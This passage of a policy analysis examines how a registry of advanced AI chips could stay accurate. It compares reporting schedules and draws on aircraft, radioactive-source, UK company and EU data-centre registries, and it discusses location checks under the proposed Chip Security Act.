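| Truthful quarterly lists alone | 3.2% on average |
| Truthful half-yearly lists alone | 5.6% on average |
| Truthful yearly lists alone | 10.1% on average |

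Event-triggered reports do better than quarterly lists for a little under two years and worse after that. The figures for event-triggered reports don't include the time holders have to file. If everyone took seven days, the figures would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which doesn't change the order much.

The quarterly result depends on holders listing everything they have, but under the American draft, they would mostly have reported changes since the last report. If a company forgets to report a sale in April, a full list in July corrects the mistake even if the company never noticed it. A July list of changes will probably still omit the sale, so errors accumulate much as they do with event-triggered reports.

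Every design also needs a correct initial record of who holds which chips, because a report that A sold a chip to B is of limited use if A was never on record. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in means of checking compliance, expects a "census" of older chips without them, based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registries. Manufacturers' records are a reasonable start, but they generally identify the first buyer, and in the model 18% of chips have a new holder within a year.

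### Why the average misleads

All these percentages give every wrong record the same weight. In a registry of a million chips, an error rate of 1.8% means about 18,000 wrong records. Those could be for chips scattered among hundreds of companies that were slow with their paperwork, which would be fairly harmless. The same error rate could also mean that 18,000 H100s are in one undeclared building, where at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months.

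The second case is more plausible than the model implies, because people who smuggle chips choose not to report them. The model gives every transfer the same 10% chance of going unreported. But honest companies might fail to report 2% of their sales, while smugglers report none of theirs. The average would then mostly measure how common smuggling is, and would be almost no help in judging whether the registry can detect it.

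A government could also improve the registry's average accuracy without detecting any smuggling. Suppose that reminders and better software raise the share of reported transfers from 90% to 99%, and that the 1% still unreported are all smuggling. The error rate after one year falls from 1.8% to 0.18%, and officials can announce that the registry is ten times as accurate.

Smuggling also leaves gaps in the record that later sales don't correct. An honest owner who forgot to report buying a chip will probably report selling it a few years later, but a smuggler's customer won't. If smuggling removes 0.5% of the million chips from the record each year and none returns, about 25,000 are missing after five years, and the number keeps growing.

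Quarterly reports don't solve this either, because the 3.2% figure depends on everyone telling the truth. A front company can file false quarterly lists as easily as it can leave out an event report. A complete count would at least show that the chips are not where the last listed holder said they were, but not where they had gone.

The overall error rate is a poor way to judge a registry. It would be more useful to publish how many H100 equivalents are unaccounted for, how long they have been missing, and how many trace back to the same seller. For example, 10,000 missing chips warrant an investigation if they all trace back to one seller, but probably point to a problem with the forms if 200 sellers are missing 50 each.

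### How much work is a report?

The bureau estimates a total of 5,000 hours a year for all respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person.

Industry groups said this was far too low. CCIA expected a "far greater" number of hours. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) agreed in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), citing its members' experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the people each report would involve, including infrastructure operators, model testers, lawyers and the business teams that forecast customer demand. None of the three offered its own estimate. CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for one a year. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two a year and more time to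 answer questions, but none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself.

The groups are probably right that 333 hours is too low, given how many teams would have to contribute. But even ten times as much would be a small cost for companies of this size. It would total about 50,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or $10 million at an assumed $200 an hour. A single cluster at the draft's threshold, with 100,000 H100s at an assumed $40,000 each, costs $4 billion. The stronger complaint is that the reports would take up the time of a few security and testing specialists who are hard to replace.

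Less frequent filing would increase the average delay in reporting an unplanned event from about 60 days to 106 with two filings a year, and to 197 with one. Annual filing would also leave a gap in the forecasts. A report on 15 January that covers the next six months stops at 15 July, so plans for the rest of the year might not be reported before the activity took place. The Chamber's proposal would have worked only if the forecast covered at least twelve months.

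Most of the work seems to be in answering the bureau's questions; Bullock describes the quarterly notice as little more than an e-mail. A company could send the notice every quarter but answer the full set of questions once a year, or when it starts a new run or substantially changes its security. This would meet most of the industry's objection without delaying the information that goes out of date fastest.

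SIIA also warned that too much information could overwhelm the bureau and make each report less useful. CCIA raised a similar concern about the bureau's workload and wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Chaudhry wanted longer reports, with an overview of each company's safety and security measures and raw data from its tests. These requests are partly compatible, because a regulator needs raw data for only a few models. It could ask for that data when a summary looks odd and accept a short standard form for the rest.

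A chip registry would cover many more holders, but their reports would be simpler. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the companies concerned are sophisticated and fully able to track and report transfers. If 2,000 holders each spent two hours a quarter listing their chips, each would spend only one working day a year, but the total would be 16,000 hours, more than three times the bureau's estimate for the draft.

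Event-triggered reports might take less time than this. If the registry covered a million chips, 200,000 would change hands each year. If the average sale included 100 chips, there would be 2,000 sales and, since both parties report, 4,000 reports, compared with 8,000 quarterly lists. The burden of event-triggered reporting therefore depends heavily on how many chips are in each sale and whether the rules allow one report for a whole shipment.

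The American draft had companies report by e-mail, which CCIA and SIIA both considered unsafe for such sensitive information. E-mail might be manageable for 15 companies, but a chip registry would need a secure system that can take serial numbers directly from a company's inventory software.

### Batches, thresholds and deadlines

A registry can save work by letting companies report several events together. The American export rule of November 2026 does this for some sales to the five countries where it newly requires a licence. According to Katten, the exporter doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but has to report each transaction to the bureau by the first business day of the following month. The exporter therefore has about 30 days to report a sale made on 2 March, but only one day to report a sale made on 31 March.

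The average delay is about 16 days, roughly a quarter of the delay under the 2024 draft. In the model, this would leave about 0.9% of records out of date if everyone reported truthfully. An exporter with 500 sales a year would send twelve reports instead of 500. But if a monthly report is due only after a transaction, a missing report could mean either that there were no transactions or that the exporter failed to report them, as with any other event-triggered report. Adding a line for "no transactions this month" would fix this with almost no extra work.

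Another way to save work is a materiality threshold, which exempts events too small to matter. SIFMA, a trade association for financial firms, objected in its *CIRCIA Reporting Requirements Comment Letter* (2024) that a proposed American rule on reporting cyberattacks set the threshold too low and would cause a flood of reports on low-risk incidents. The same concern applies to chips. SIFMA also objected that reporting would take people away from dealing with the attack, but this applies less well to chips, since a company that has just sold some hardware isn't handling an emergency.

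If a company must report "significant" events, it first has to decide whether an event is significant, which can delay the report. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, advises authorities that use such materiality thresholds to adjust the wording so that firms report promptly. A chip registry can largely avoid this delay by using a numerical threshold, such as 100 H100 equivalents. To stop a company from splitting a sale of 1,000 chips into eleven small ones to stay below the threshold, the rule should add up all sales between the same two groups of companies over, say, 30 days.

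An even better rule would require sellers to report every sale and use the threshold only to set the deadline. They might have to report a sale of 1,000 chips within a week and a sale of 20 in the next monthly batch. A smuggler who bought 90 chips a month to stay below the threshold would still appear in the monthly reports, and after a year the regulator could see that one buyer had collected 1,080.

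Deadlines could also depend on the kind of event. One possible schedule is:

| Event | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a large run or cluster | When the company commits money to it | 14 days, and always before work begins |
| Sale of 100 or more H100 equivalents | Delivery | 7 days, for both parties |
| Change of control of a large holder | Completion of the deal | The same day |
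| Theft or unexplained loss | Discovery | 3 days |
| Smaller sale | Delivery | First working day of the next month |

The deadline for a change of control can be short because the parties know the date in advance and their lawyers can prepare the form. A theft needs a quick report because the trail goes cold, but three days gives the holder time to check that the chips aren't simply in another room. (A failed location check could be a trigger as well.)

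Sometimes a reporting deadline has to run from the date of discovery, but this rewards companies that don't look for problems. If a holder counts its chips once a year, it can discover a theft eleven months late and still report it on time. Chaudhry's one-week deadline for unforeseen behaviour has the same weakness, because a developer that rarely tests a model will seldom discover such behaviour. The usual remedy is to run the deadline from when the company knew or should have known, and to set a minimum frequency for counting or testing. Too many different deadlines would also cause mistakes, so a schedule with many more than this one would probably do more harm than good.

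### Combining the two

Event-triggered reports are fast, and a missing periodic report is easy to notice, so it makes sense to require both, as several proposals do. Chaudhry would have data centres update their list of chips routinely and notify the government promptly of large acquisitions. Sastry and colleagues would use audits to check their ledger of transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system for controlling AI hardware, combines a central registry with routine audits of large sites by certified third parties. New York's rule for developers also requires both kinds of report, though its two-year interval is long given that a large training run takes a few months.

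In the model, combining the two kinds of report removes most of the honest errors but leaves the dishonest ones. Suppose again that holders fail to report 10% of transfers when they happen. If these are all honest mistakes that the next quarterly list corrects, the share of wrong records falls to about 0.3%, plus a similar share for transfers still within the filing period. If half of the missing reports are deliberate, and the same companies also falsify their quarterly lists, the share still reaches about 3.3% after five years, nearly all of it from the deliberate half. Removing the honest errors still helps, because inspectors who no longer have to sort through thousands of clerical mistakes can use that time to investigate cases that might be smuggling.

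The quarterly statement works best if it includes a chip count, which the regulator can check against reported purchases and sales. A company that had 10,000 chips in January, then reported buying 2,000 and selling 500, should have 11,500 in April. If it declares 11,400, either someone has miscounted or 100 chips have left without a report. The regulator can't make this check if the company declares only that it had "no unreported changes".

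Reporting the same sale twice also creates problems. A company may put off an event report because the sale will appear in the quarterly list anyway, so late event reports need their own penalty even when the quarterly list is correct. The two reports may also give different dates or serial numbers. The registry could reduce the work and the contradictions by filling in the quarterly list from earlier event reports and asking the holder to correct it. But this makes it easier for holders to confirm the list without reading it. As a simple safeguard, the registry could ask each holder to enter its total before seeing the registry's figure.

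Reports from people other than the holder help when both scheduled reports and reports triggered by a change fail. Chaudhry wanted a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and IAPS wanted a voluntary one for employees and outsiders. A technician who sees colleagues load unregistered chips into a van could report it without waiting for the next filing date. The regulator should also be able to ask questions between filing dates. The FSB advises financial authorities to collect information as needed alongside firms' regular reports.

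How often a holder should file a periodic report probably depends on how many chips it has. A company with 100,000 chips could file quarterly with little effort, and an error in its record could hide a whole cluster. A yearly statement would be enough for a university with 150 chips, provided it still reported sales when they happened. The regulator would also need a fixed response to a missing statement, such as a reminder after a week and a visit after a month, because holders will soon notice if nobody follows up.

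## What registries of aircraft, radioactive sources, companies and data centres show

Governments already run registries on each of these schedules. American aircraft owners report changes as they happen and, since 2010, have also had to renew their registration on fixed dates. Holders of dangerous radioactive sources report every transfer by the next business day and check their inventory once a year. In 2017, British companies switched from updating information about their owners yearly to updating it within weeks of a change. Large European data centres file once a year. Only the aircraft and data-centre registries seem to have estimates of how many records are wrong or missing, and both estimates are higher than any error rate in the model of record errors.

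### Aircraft certificates that never expired

Until 2010, an American aircraft registration lasted indefinitely. Owners had to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if they sold or scrapped the aircraft or changed address, and someone had to report an owner's death, but many of these reports never arrived. FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the rule that ended this system, estimated that about a third of the 357,000 records were inaccurate. Its more detailed forecasts use a starting error rate of 36.5%.

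In the model, errors from event-triggered reports levelled off at 10%, partly because later sales corrected earlier mistakes. A scrapped aircraft is never sold again, so if its last owner doesn't report the scrapping, the entry stays wrong permanently, and such entries accumulate over the decades.

The FAA had already tried adding periodic reports. Owners had to file every year from 1970 to 1978, and from 1980 whenever three years passed without certain kinds of recorded activity. Many forms came back undeliverable or were never returned. The agency could revoke the certificate of an owner who didn't answer, but many revocation orders also came back undeliverable. Even then it kept the aircraft on the register, because a new owner might still be flying it and the FAA didn't want to give its number to a second aircraft.

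The FAA eventually told owners that they needn't return the three-yearly form if nothing had changed. This saved work, but the agency couldn't tell an owner with nothing to report from one who had died or sold the aircraft years ago. Some commenters on the new rule wanted the FAA to keep the form and fine owners who ignored it. The agency replied that it already had those powers, but a fine is little use against an owner whose address is wrong.

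The 2010 rule instead gave every certificate an expiry date. Owners had to re-register over a three-year period and then renew every three years. The FAA sends a reminder six months before expiry and another if the owner hasn't applied by the end of a three-month filing window. An aircraft needs a valid registration to fly legally, so an owner who does nothing can end up with a grounded aircraft. Under the old system, an owner who did nothing faced few consequences.

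The FAA compared three renewal intervals before choosing one:

| Design | Forecast error rate | Wrong records | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, no expiry | 36.5% | 132,100 | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every 7 years | 21.7% | 68,900 | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every 5 years | 12.5% | 37,600 | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every 3 years | 5.7% | 18,800 | $29.9 million |

Shortening the interval from seven years to five costs about $200 for each wrong record avoided, and shortening it from five to three costs about $860. Even so, $30 million over 20 years is only about $4 per aircraft per year.

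These forecasts were made before the rule took effect, so they don't show how accurate the register became. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to lengthen the three-year interval to seven years for private aircraft, and in January 2023 the agency did so for all aircraft. The 2010 forecast suggests that a seven-year interval would leave more than a fifth of the records wrong, though that estimate may be out of date.

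### What an expiry date would do for chips

Part of the improvement in the FAA's forecast comes from deleting records. If an owner doesn't renew, the agency eventually cancels the registration number, and the entry no longer counts as an error even though nobody has found the aircraft. This is acceptable for aviation because many of the unclaimed aircraft are presumably scrap, and any that still fly carry a painted number that anyone can look up.

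A chip registry would make a serious mistake if it cancelled the entry of every chip whose holder failed to renew. Its error rate would soon fall, but it would have discarded its records of the chips the government most wanted to find. When a chip's registration expires, the registry should list the chip as missing and keep the last holder answerable for it. The FAA takes a similar precaution on a smaller scale by keeping its old files permanently and waiting five years to reissue a cancelled number, in case the first aircraft is still in use.

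The old aircraft register also let a seller end its responsibility alone. About 17,000 aircraft had been listed as "Sale Reported" for more than six months. The seller had told the FAA about the sale, which ended the registration, but no buyer had completed a new one. The 2010 rule lets the FAA cancel the registration number if nobody applies to register the aircraft within six months. A chip registry could avoid this problem by keeping the seller responsible until the buyer confirms the sale.

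Keeping in touch with holders should be easier for chips than for aircraft. Many aircraft belong to private individuals, who may move or die, while most advanced chips belong to companies with staff who can file reports. But a chip registry that lists the owner, operator and lender separately would have more addresses to maintain. The FAA refused a commenter's request to send reminders to lessees and lenders too, partly because it would have had to keep their addresses current.

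A three-year interval would probably be too long for chips. An aircraft can fly for decades, but a data-centre chip may be out of date in five years. At the model's assumed resale rate, about 45% of chips would change hands at least once in three years.

The bigger problem is that an H100 works just as well after its registration has expired. Nobody checks a chip's registration before using it, as a pilot checks an aircraft's certificate before take-off. The government could create a similar check by forbidding manufacturers to repair unregistered chips or supply software updates for them, and by requiring lenders and buyers to ask for a current certificate. These measures would matter to a cloud company but much less to a smuggler's customer, who has already given up official support, so an expiry date would mainly keep honest companies' records current.

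### Radioactive sources: a next-day report and a yearly count

Hospitals and factories use small sealed capsules of radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The strongest can kill someone who handles them without shielding, and a terrorist could use one to contaminate a city. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore adopted rules in November 2006 for a National Source Tracking System, which covers the two most dangerous categories. (Nuclear material that could go into a bomb has a separate accounting system.)

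The design combines most of the features recommended so far for a chip registry. The manufacturer must give each source a unique serial number. Every licensee began by reporting its whole inventory. Since then, licensees have had until the end of the next business day to report each source they make, send, receive, dismantle or dispose of. Both parties to a transfer report it. Once a year, each licensee compares its inventory with the system's record and resolves any differences.

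Reporting takes little work. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*, which summarises an official notice, the NRC estimates that 977 respondents file 17,825 reports a year, taking 2,181 hours in total, or about 18 reports per respondent and seven minutes per report. The imagined registry of a million chips would receive 4,000 event reports a year if the average sale included 100 chips, and 16,000 if it included 25, which is still fewer than the NRC receives. A next-day deadline therefore looks feasible for simple facts such as a serial number and a buyer's name, though not for an account of how a company protects its model weights.

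There is much less evidence that the system is accurate, and it is unclear how many of its records are wrong. *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System*, by the agency's inspector general, recommended looking for alternatives to the smart cards that licensees used to log in, such as requiring cards only from some types of licensee, chosen according to risk. Presumably small users found the cards more trouble than they were worth. A chip registry would also have to balance security against ease of access. Industry groups have already objected to sending sensitive reports by e-mail, but a login that takes weeks to obtain would make a next-day deadline impossible to meet.

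### Small sources that add up

Criticism has mostly been about what the system leaves out. NRC's *U.S. Government Accountability Office Recommendations Addressing the Security of Radiological Sources* lists seven open priority recommendations from four reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One is to extend tracking to category 3, the next most dangerous group.

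GAO was concerned that someone could buy several category 3 sources and end up with as much material as a category 2 source contains. In an undercover test for its 2016 report, its staff posed as a company, obtained a licence and got sellers to commit to supplying that much. The NRC still decided against adding category 3 sources to the system and against security requirements meant to stop people accumulating them. It later declined to approve a draft rule with other improvements.

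A chip registry that exempted small sales would have the same weakness, probably with worse consequences, because buyers can collect chips inside the United States without a licence. The total also matters more, since 10,000 H100s are enough for a large training run but one is of little use.

### Sources nobody uses any more

When a hospital replaces an old treatment machine, it may lock the radioactive source in a storeroom for years because disposal is expensive. Storing the source doesn't trigger a report, because the hospital hasn't transferred, dismantled or disposed of it. The source stays in the record under the hospital's name, and the hospital has to account for it every year. Without the yearly count, a source could vanish from the storeroom and stay listed indefinitely.

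However, a correct entry doesn't keep a radioactive source safe. One of the four GAO reports, from 2024, concerns the security of sources no longer in use, so the auditors evidently thought tracking had not made them secure.

Holders of unwanted radioactive sources may neglect or abandon them because disposal costs money. A holder of old AI chips, or an employee with a key to the storeroom, may instead sell them, since an unwanted H100 can be worth thousands of dollars.

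Radioactive sources are also easier to police than chips, because a stray source can set off a detector at a port or scrapyard and anyone who steals one risks serious injury. Chips pose no such danger, trigger no detectors, and fit in a suitcase among other electronics. The NRC can also revoke a licensee's right to hold any sources, whereas a registry without licences can only impose penalties. Chips would therefore need at least as much physical counting as radioactive sources to reach the same confidence, even though losing a single chip matters far less.

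### The British switch from yearly updates to events

Since 2016, British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control", broadly anyone who owns more than a quarter of the company or controls it in some other way. At first they sent this information to Companies House, the national company register, with their annual confirmation statement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Register of persons with significant control*. A new company had to provide it when it registered, or state that it had no such person.

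From 26 June 2017, companies had to report each change on new forms when it happened instead of waiting for a yearly statement, according to Companies House's *Changes that affect you* (2016, later updated). Lewis Silkin's *People with Significant Control* (2017) says that a company has 14 days to enter the change in its own register and another 14 to send it to Companies House. Under the yearly system, a change at a random time of year would have waited about six months on average, so the 28-day limit made reporting much faster when companies complied.

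But the 28 days start only after the company has learned of the change, obtained all the details and, where necessary, confirmed them. If an investor buys control through a chain of foreign companies and tells nobody, the 28 days never start. The yearly statement had the same problem, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. For chips, this is another reason to require anyone who acquires control of a holder to tell the holder promptly.

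The events that trigger a filing are fairly well chosen. Your Company Formations' *What Changed in the Companies House PSC Rules in June 2017?* lists them, including a person gaining or losing significant control and a person's stake moving from one band to another. The bands start above 25%, above 50% and at 75%. An investor who goes from 30% to 45% stays within a band, so no new filing is needed, while a move from 45% to 55% requires one. A chip registry could use the same approach for changes in who owns a chip holder, where the question is usually who has control and the exact percentage matters little.

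After the change, companies still have to file an annual statement confirming that they have filed everything required, including changes of control. Britain therefore combines event-triggered reports with a periodic one, but the periodic one contains only this assurance, which Companies House can't compare with anything. A full annual list of owners would be easier to check against earlier filings, and a dishonest company would have to repeat its false statement in detail.

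### Did the register become more accurate?

There seems to be no published error rate for the register before or after June 2017, so nobody can say how much the faster timetable improved it. The switch made honest filings more recent but didn't correct false ones, because Companies House had very little power to question what companies sent it. Parliament didn't give it the power to query and reject suspicious information until the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. By then, seven years of running the register had evidently convinced the government that a tighter deadline could not replace checking.

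The penalties were also small. *The Information about People with Significant Control (Amendment) Regulations 2017* (2017) set a maximum fine of £1,000 (level 3 on the British scale), plus up to a tenth of that for each day the offence continues. A company that hid a change for a year would risk about £37,500. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, that is little more than the price of one H100, so a holder of 5,000 could treat it as a minor business expense. Penalties for a chip registry should rise with the number of chips involved.

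An inspector can check chips directly, by going to the recorded address and counting them or by having each one sign a message with its private key. Control of a company is harder to check because it may rest on a private agreement that no inspector will ever see. But a chip registry also has to record who controls each holder, and it would probably rely on national company registers for this. A false entry at Companies House would then produce a false entry for every chip the company holds, even if each chip was at its recorded address.

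### European data centres: how many should have reported?

The European database of data centres is the closest of the four to a registry of AI hardware, although its purpose is to save energy. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and other figures. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year. Sites that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

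Consultants assessed the first round for the Commission in European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). They counted reports from 770 data centres out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. The share varied enormously, even among the seven countries with more than 100 data centres:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
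| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Other 20 countries | 718 | 127 | 18% |

Without Germany, the overall share falls to 25%. Germany's own national law, which requires reports from 300 kilowatts upwards, may explain part of its lead. Six countries supplied no usable data.

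Nobody knows how many sites had to report, so the 35% isn't a compliance rate. The estimate of 2,199 comes largely from a commercial directory in which data centres list themselves voluntarily, and it includes an unknown number below 500 kilowatts. Only 608 of the 770 sites that reported were above 500 kilowatts. The consultants also cite a source with a German total of 529 instead of 456, which would reduce the share of German sites that reported to 63%. No government could give the consultants a complete count of the data centres in its country.

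The periodic deadline was much less useful because nobody had a complete list of the sites that should have filed. A chip registry would have a clear advantage, because manufacturers' sales records would identify at least a first buyer to ask about each chip.

### Why operators didn't file, and what they got wrong

The consultants found that the gaps arose partly because some governments sent their data late and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. Some operators also had technical trouble, especially when uploading many sites at once. These problems may well fade after a few rounds of reporting.

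Colocation is harder to fix because more than half of the reporting sites rent space to other companies, and the landlord often doesn't know what its tenants' servers are doing or is bound by contract not to disclose it. A landlord asked to list the chips in its building would have the same difficulty, which is another reason to treat the chips' operator as their holder.

The form was also long, with 24 indicators, including the average temperature of waste heat and the types of refrigerant. Operators could leave out many of these in the first round if they explained why. All of them gave the year their site opened, but only about 73% gave a usable waste-heat temperature. In the Netherlands, 31 of the 85 sites didn't state their installed power, although that figure determines whether a site has to report. A chip's entry would be much shorter, and a company could take most of it from its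 existing inventory.

A completed field can still be wrong. Sites declared an average of 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, but their average reported energy use for the year is equivalent to a constant draw of 2,261 kilowatts. The median figures are much more plausible, at 1,287 kilowatts installed and about 911 in use. One likely explanation is that somebody entered watts instead of kilowatts. A single 10-megawatt site that made this mistake would raise the average by almost 14,000 kilowatts. The consultants also suspected confusion over units elsewhere in the data.

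Software could have caught such an entry on the day it arrived by comparing installed power with energy use. Similar software for a chip registry could compare the number of chips declared with the building's power supply. A company that declares 100,000 H100s in a building with a 10-megawatt supply has either miscounted or isn't running most of them.

### Later rounds, secrecy and labels

Worries about confidentiality compromised the second round, in 2025, and the quality of the data was still a concern, according to *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) by Uptime Institute, a company that advises data-centre operators. *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses an investigation by journalists, who found that many operators don't report at all. They also found that a confidentiality clause, added to the Commission's framework after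 industry lobbying, keeps each site's energy and water use from the public.

The Commission now wants to give operators a yearly label for each site in return for filing. Under a regulation it published on 21 September 2026, the database would produce the labels, which would grade each site's energy and water efficiency. The European Parliament and the EU's governments then had two months to object, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. Only sites that have filed will get one, and national governments will have time to check the filings before the labels are issued.

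Customers can ask to see a data centre's label, as they can with an aircraft certificate. The label is a weaker incentive, though, because a data centre can operate without one, and an operator expecting a poor grade may prefer not to have it. A chip certificate would work better if it showed only that the holder's record was current. Every honest holder could then get one, and lenders could refuse to accept chips as collateral without it.

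Even with labels and more complete filings, yearly reporting would be too slow for AI hardware. The filing due each May covers the previous calendar year, so a site that opened in January 2025 and filled up with accelerators by March would not have had to report its 2025 figures until May 2026. By then, its owner could have finished several large training runs.

When a register is public, outsiders can find its errors for free, a benefit that a chip registry would struggle to reproduce. The Netherlands released its second-round figures before any other country and more openly, which let outsiders see the remaining errors, according to Uptime Institute. Anyone can also search the American aircraft register or Companies House and point out an entry that looks wrong. A government couldn't publish the addresses of 100,000 H100s without helping thieves and foreign spies, so it would have to pay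 auditors to find mistakes. It could still publish each large company's total, perhaps a year late, and investors and journalists could compare it with what the company had told its shareholders about its spending on chips.

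## Chips that move: relocation, resale abroad and location checks

A company's declared total can match its purchase and sale records even when some of its chips are in a different country from the one on record. Suppose a Singaporean cloud company holds 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and trucks 2,000 of them to another of its buildings, in Thailand. Because it hasn't sold the chips, no buyer or seller files a report. At the end of the quarter the company truthfully declares 5,000 chips. The regulator gets the same total by adding up the company's purchases and sales, so the registry still lists all 5,000 in Malaysia.

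If holders had to list their chips by site, an honest company would record the move in its next quarterly list, but a dishonest one would keep listing all 5,000 chips in Malaysia. Comparing that company's lists with each other would never reveal the move.

Export law covers some relocations. Sending chips from Malaysia to Thailand is a re-export under American rules and can need a licence even if the owner stays the same. Moving them between Malaysian cities generally falls outside those rules, which count a move within a country as a transfer only when the end use or end user changes.

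### Notice before a shipment

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or ship them through the country, and told companies to notify it at least 30 days beforehand. This lets officials ask about the destination before the chips leave Malaysia. Companies don't need the permit to move chips within the country, and smugglers won't apply for it.

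A thirty-day notice period would also be a long wait for a company sending a failed chip abroad for repair. A registry could require advance notice only for large cross-border shipments and let holders report small ones in a monthly batch.

Reports of relocations are weaker evidence than reports of sales. In a sale, the buyer and seller each have a reason to correct the other's mistakes, but a company that moves its own chips reports both the departure and the arrival. Confirmation has to come from someone else, such as a customs office, a carrier or the landlord at the new site, or from the chips themselves.

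### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would make this kind of evidence a condition of selling AI chips abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House followed six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Huizenga proposed the most detailed recent version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

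The amendment covers chips under classification 3A090, computers that contain them and some related or equivalent products. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products not designed or marketed for data centres.

Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the department names. The text accepts several kinds of mechanism:

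- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved destination.
- **Attestations.** An American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the department considers reliable periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The American company or its subsidiaries must certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
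- **Signal timing.** A trusted server exchanges messages with the chip and uses the delay to limit how far away the chip can be.
- **Anything else** that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. For example, an American cloud company might only have to attest to its chips in Germany, while a new reseller in a country with a smuggling problem might have to accept audits and signal timing. The amendment doesn't authorise the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

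If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, the department would have to send Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by 30 July, propose regulations by 28 September and issue a final rule by 1 January 2028. It would then review the mechanisms every year from 2029 to 2032 and could require better ones. It could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily, but only after meeting further conditions and giving Congress a detailed numerical justification.

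### A record the government may keep

The amendment permits something close to a registry but doesn't require one. The department "may" keep a record of covered products that includes each one's location and current end user. It may also verify ownership and location abroad, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security. That list doesn't mention end users, though a company that runs its own data centre is presumably involved in the chips' physical security.

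If the department used these powers fully, the United States would have a registry of exported AI chips. But the department could decide not to, and the text doesn't set a date for starting the record or an interval for updating it. A department short of money might just let exporters keep their own evidence and ask for it when something looked wrong.

The final rule also "may", but need not, require companies to tell the department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern. Signs of tampering would count as such a failure. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If 300 chips in a Thai data centre stopped responding because of a faulty firmware update, the operator could fix the fault before having to report it. The length of this period matters a great deal because a truck could carry chips across several borders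 in a few days.

An earlier, stricter draft, marked up in July 2025 and published by the House Rules Committee, would have required licensed exporters to report promptly any credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its specified location. An exporter who learned that chips approved for Malaysia were in Thailand would have had to report it. The 2026 text covers diversion to destinations of concern, so the department might never learn of the same move unless it used its power to keep a record. The change makes the bill easier to comply with but less useful for building a registry.

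The amendment also excludes chips inside the United States. A relocation from Ohio to Texas would go unrecorded, and so would a domestic sale that begins a smuggling route. A smuggler who buys chips in California and ships them out under a false description never declares a chip export, so nobody fits a mechanism at the border. A manufacturer could solve this by building the same software into every chip it sells, but the amendment doesn't require this.

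### From amendment to defence bill

Putting the act into the defence bill improved the act's chances of passing, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century. Accounts differ on how far the act had got by November 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes it as already part of the Senate's version. But Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes chip-export curbs as a proposed Senate amendment as late as 23 November, and says the House-passed version had nothing comparable. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised wording that month.

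On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put the act and two related bills into the final package. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says the bills went through with minimal changes. The only change it describes in detail affects the servicing of chip-making equipment, which a different bill covers. The final text was still unpublished and Congress had not yet voted on it, so the act was not law. Bloomberg describes the core requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on chips sent abroad, which fits the June amendment. Whether the smaller provisions survived, including the optional record and the exclusion of chips inside the United States, depends on the final wording.

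### How a delay becomes a distance

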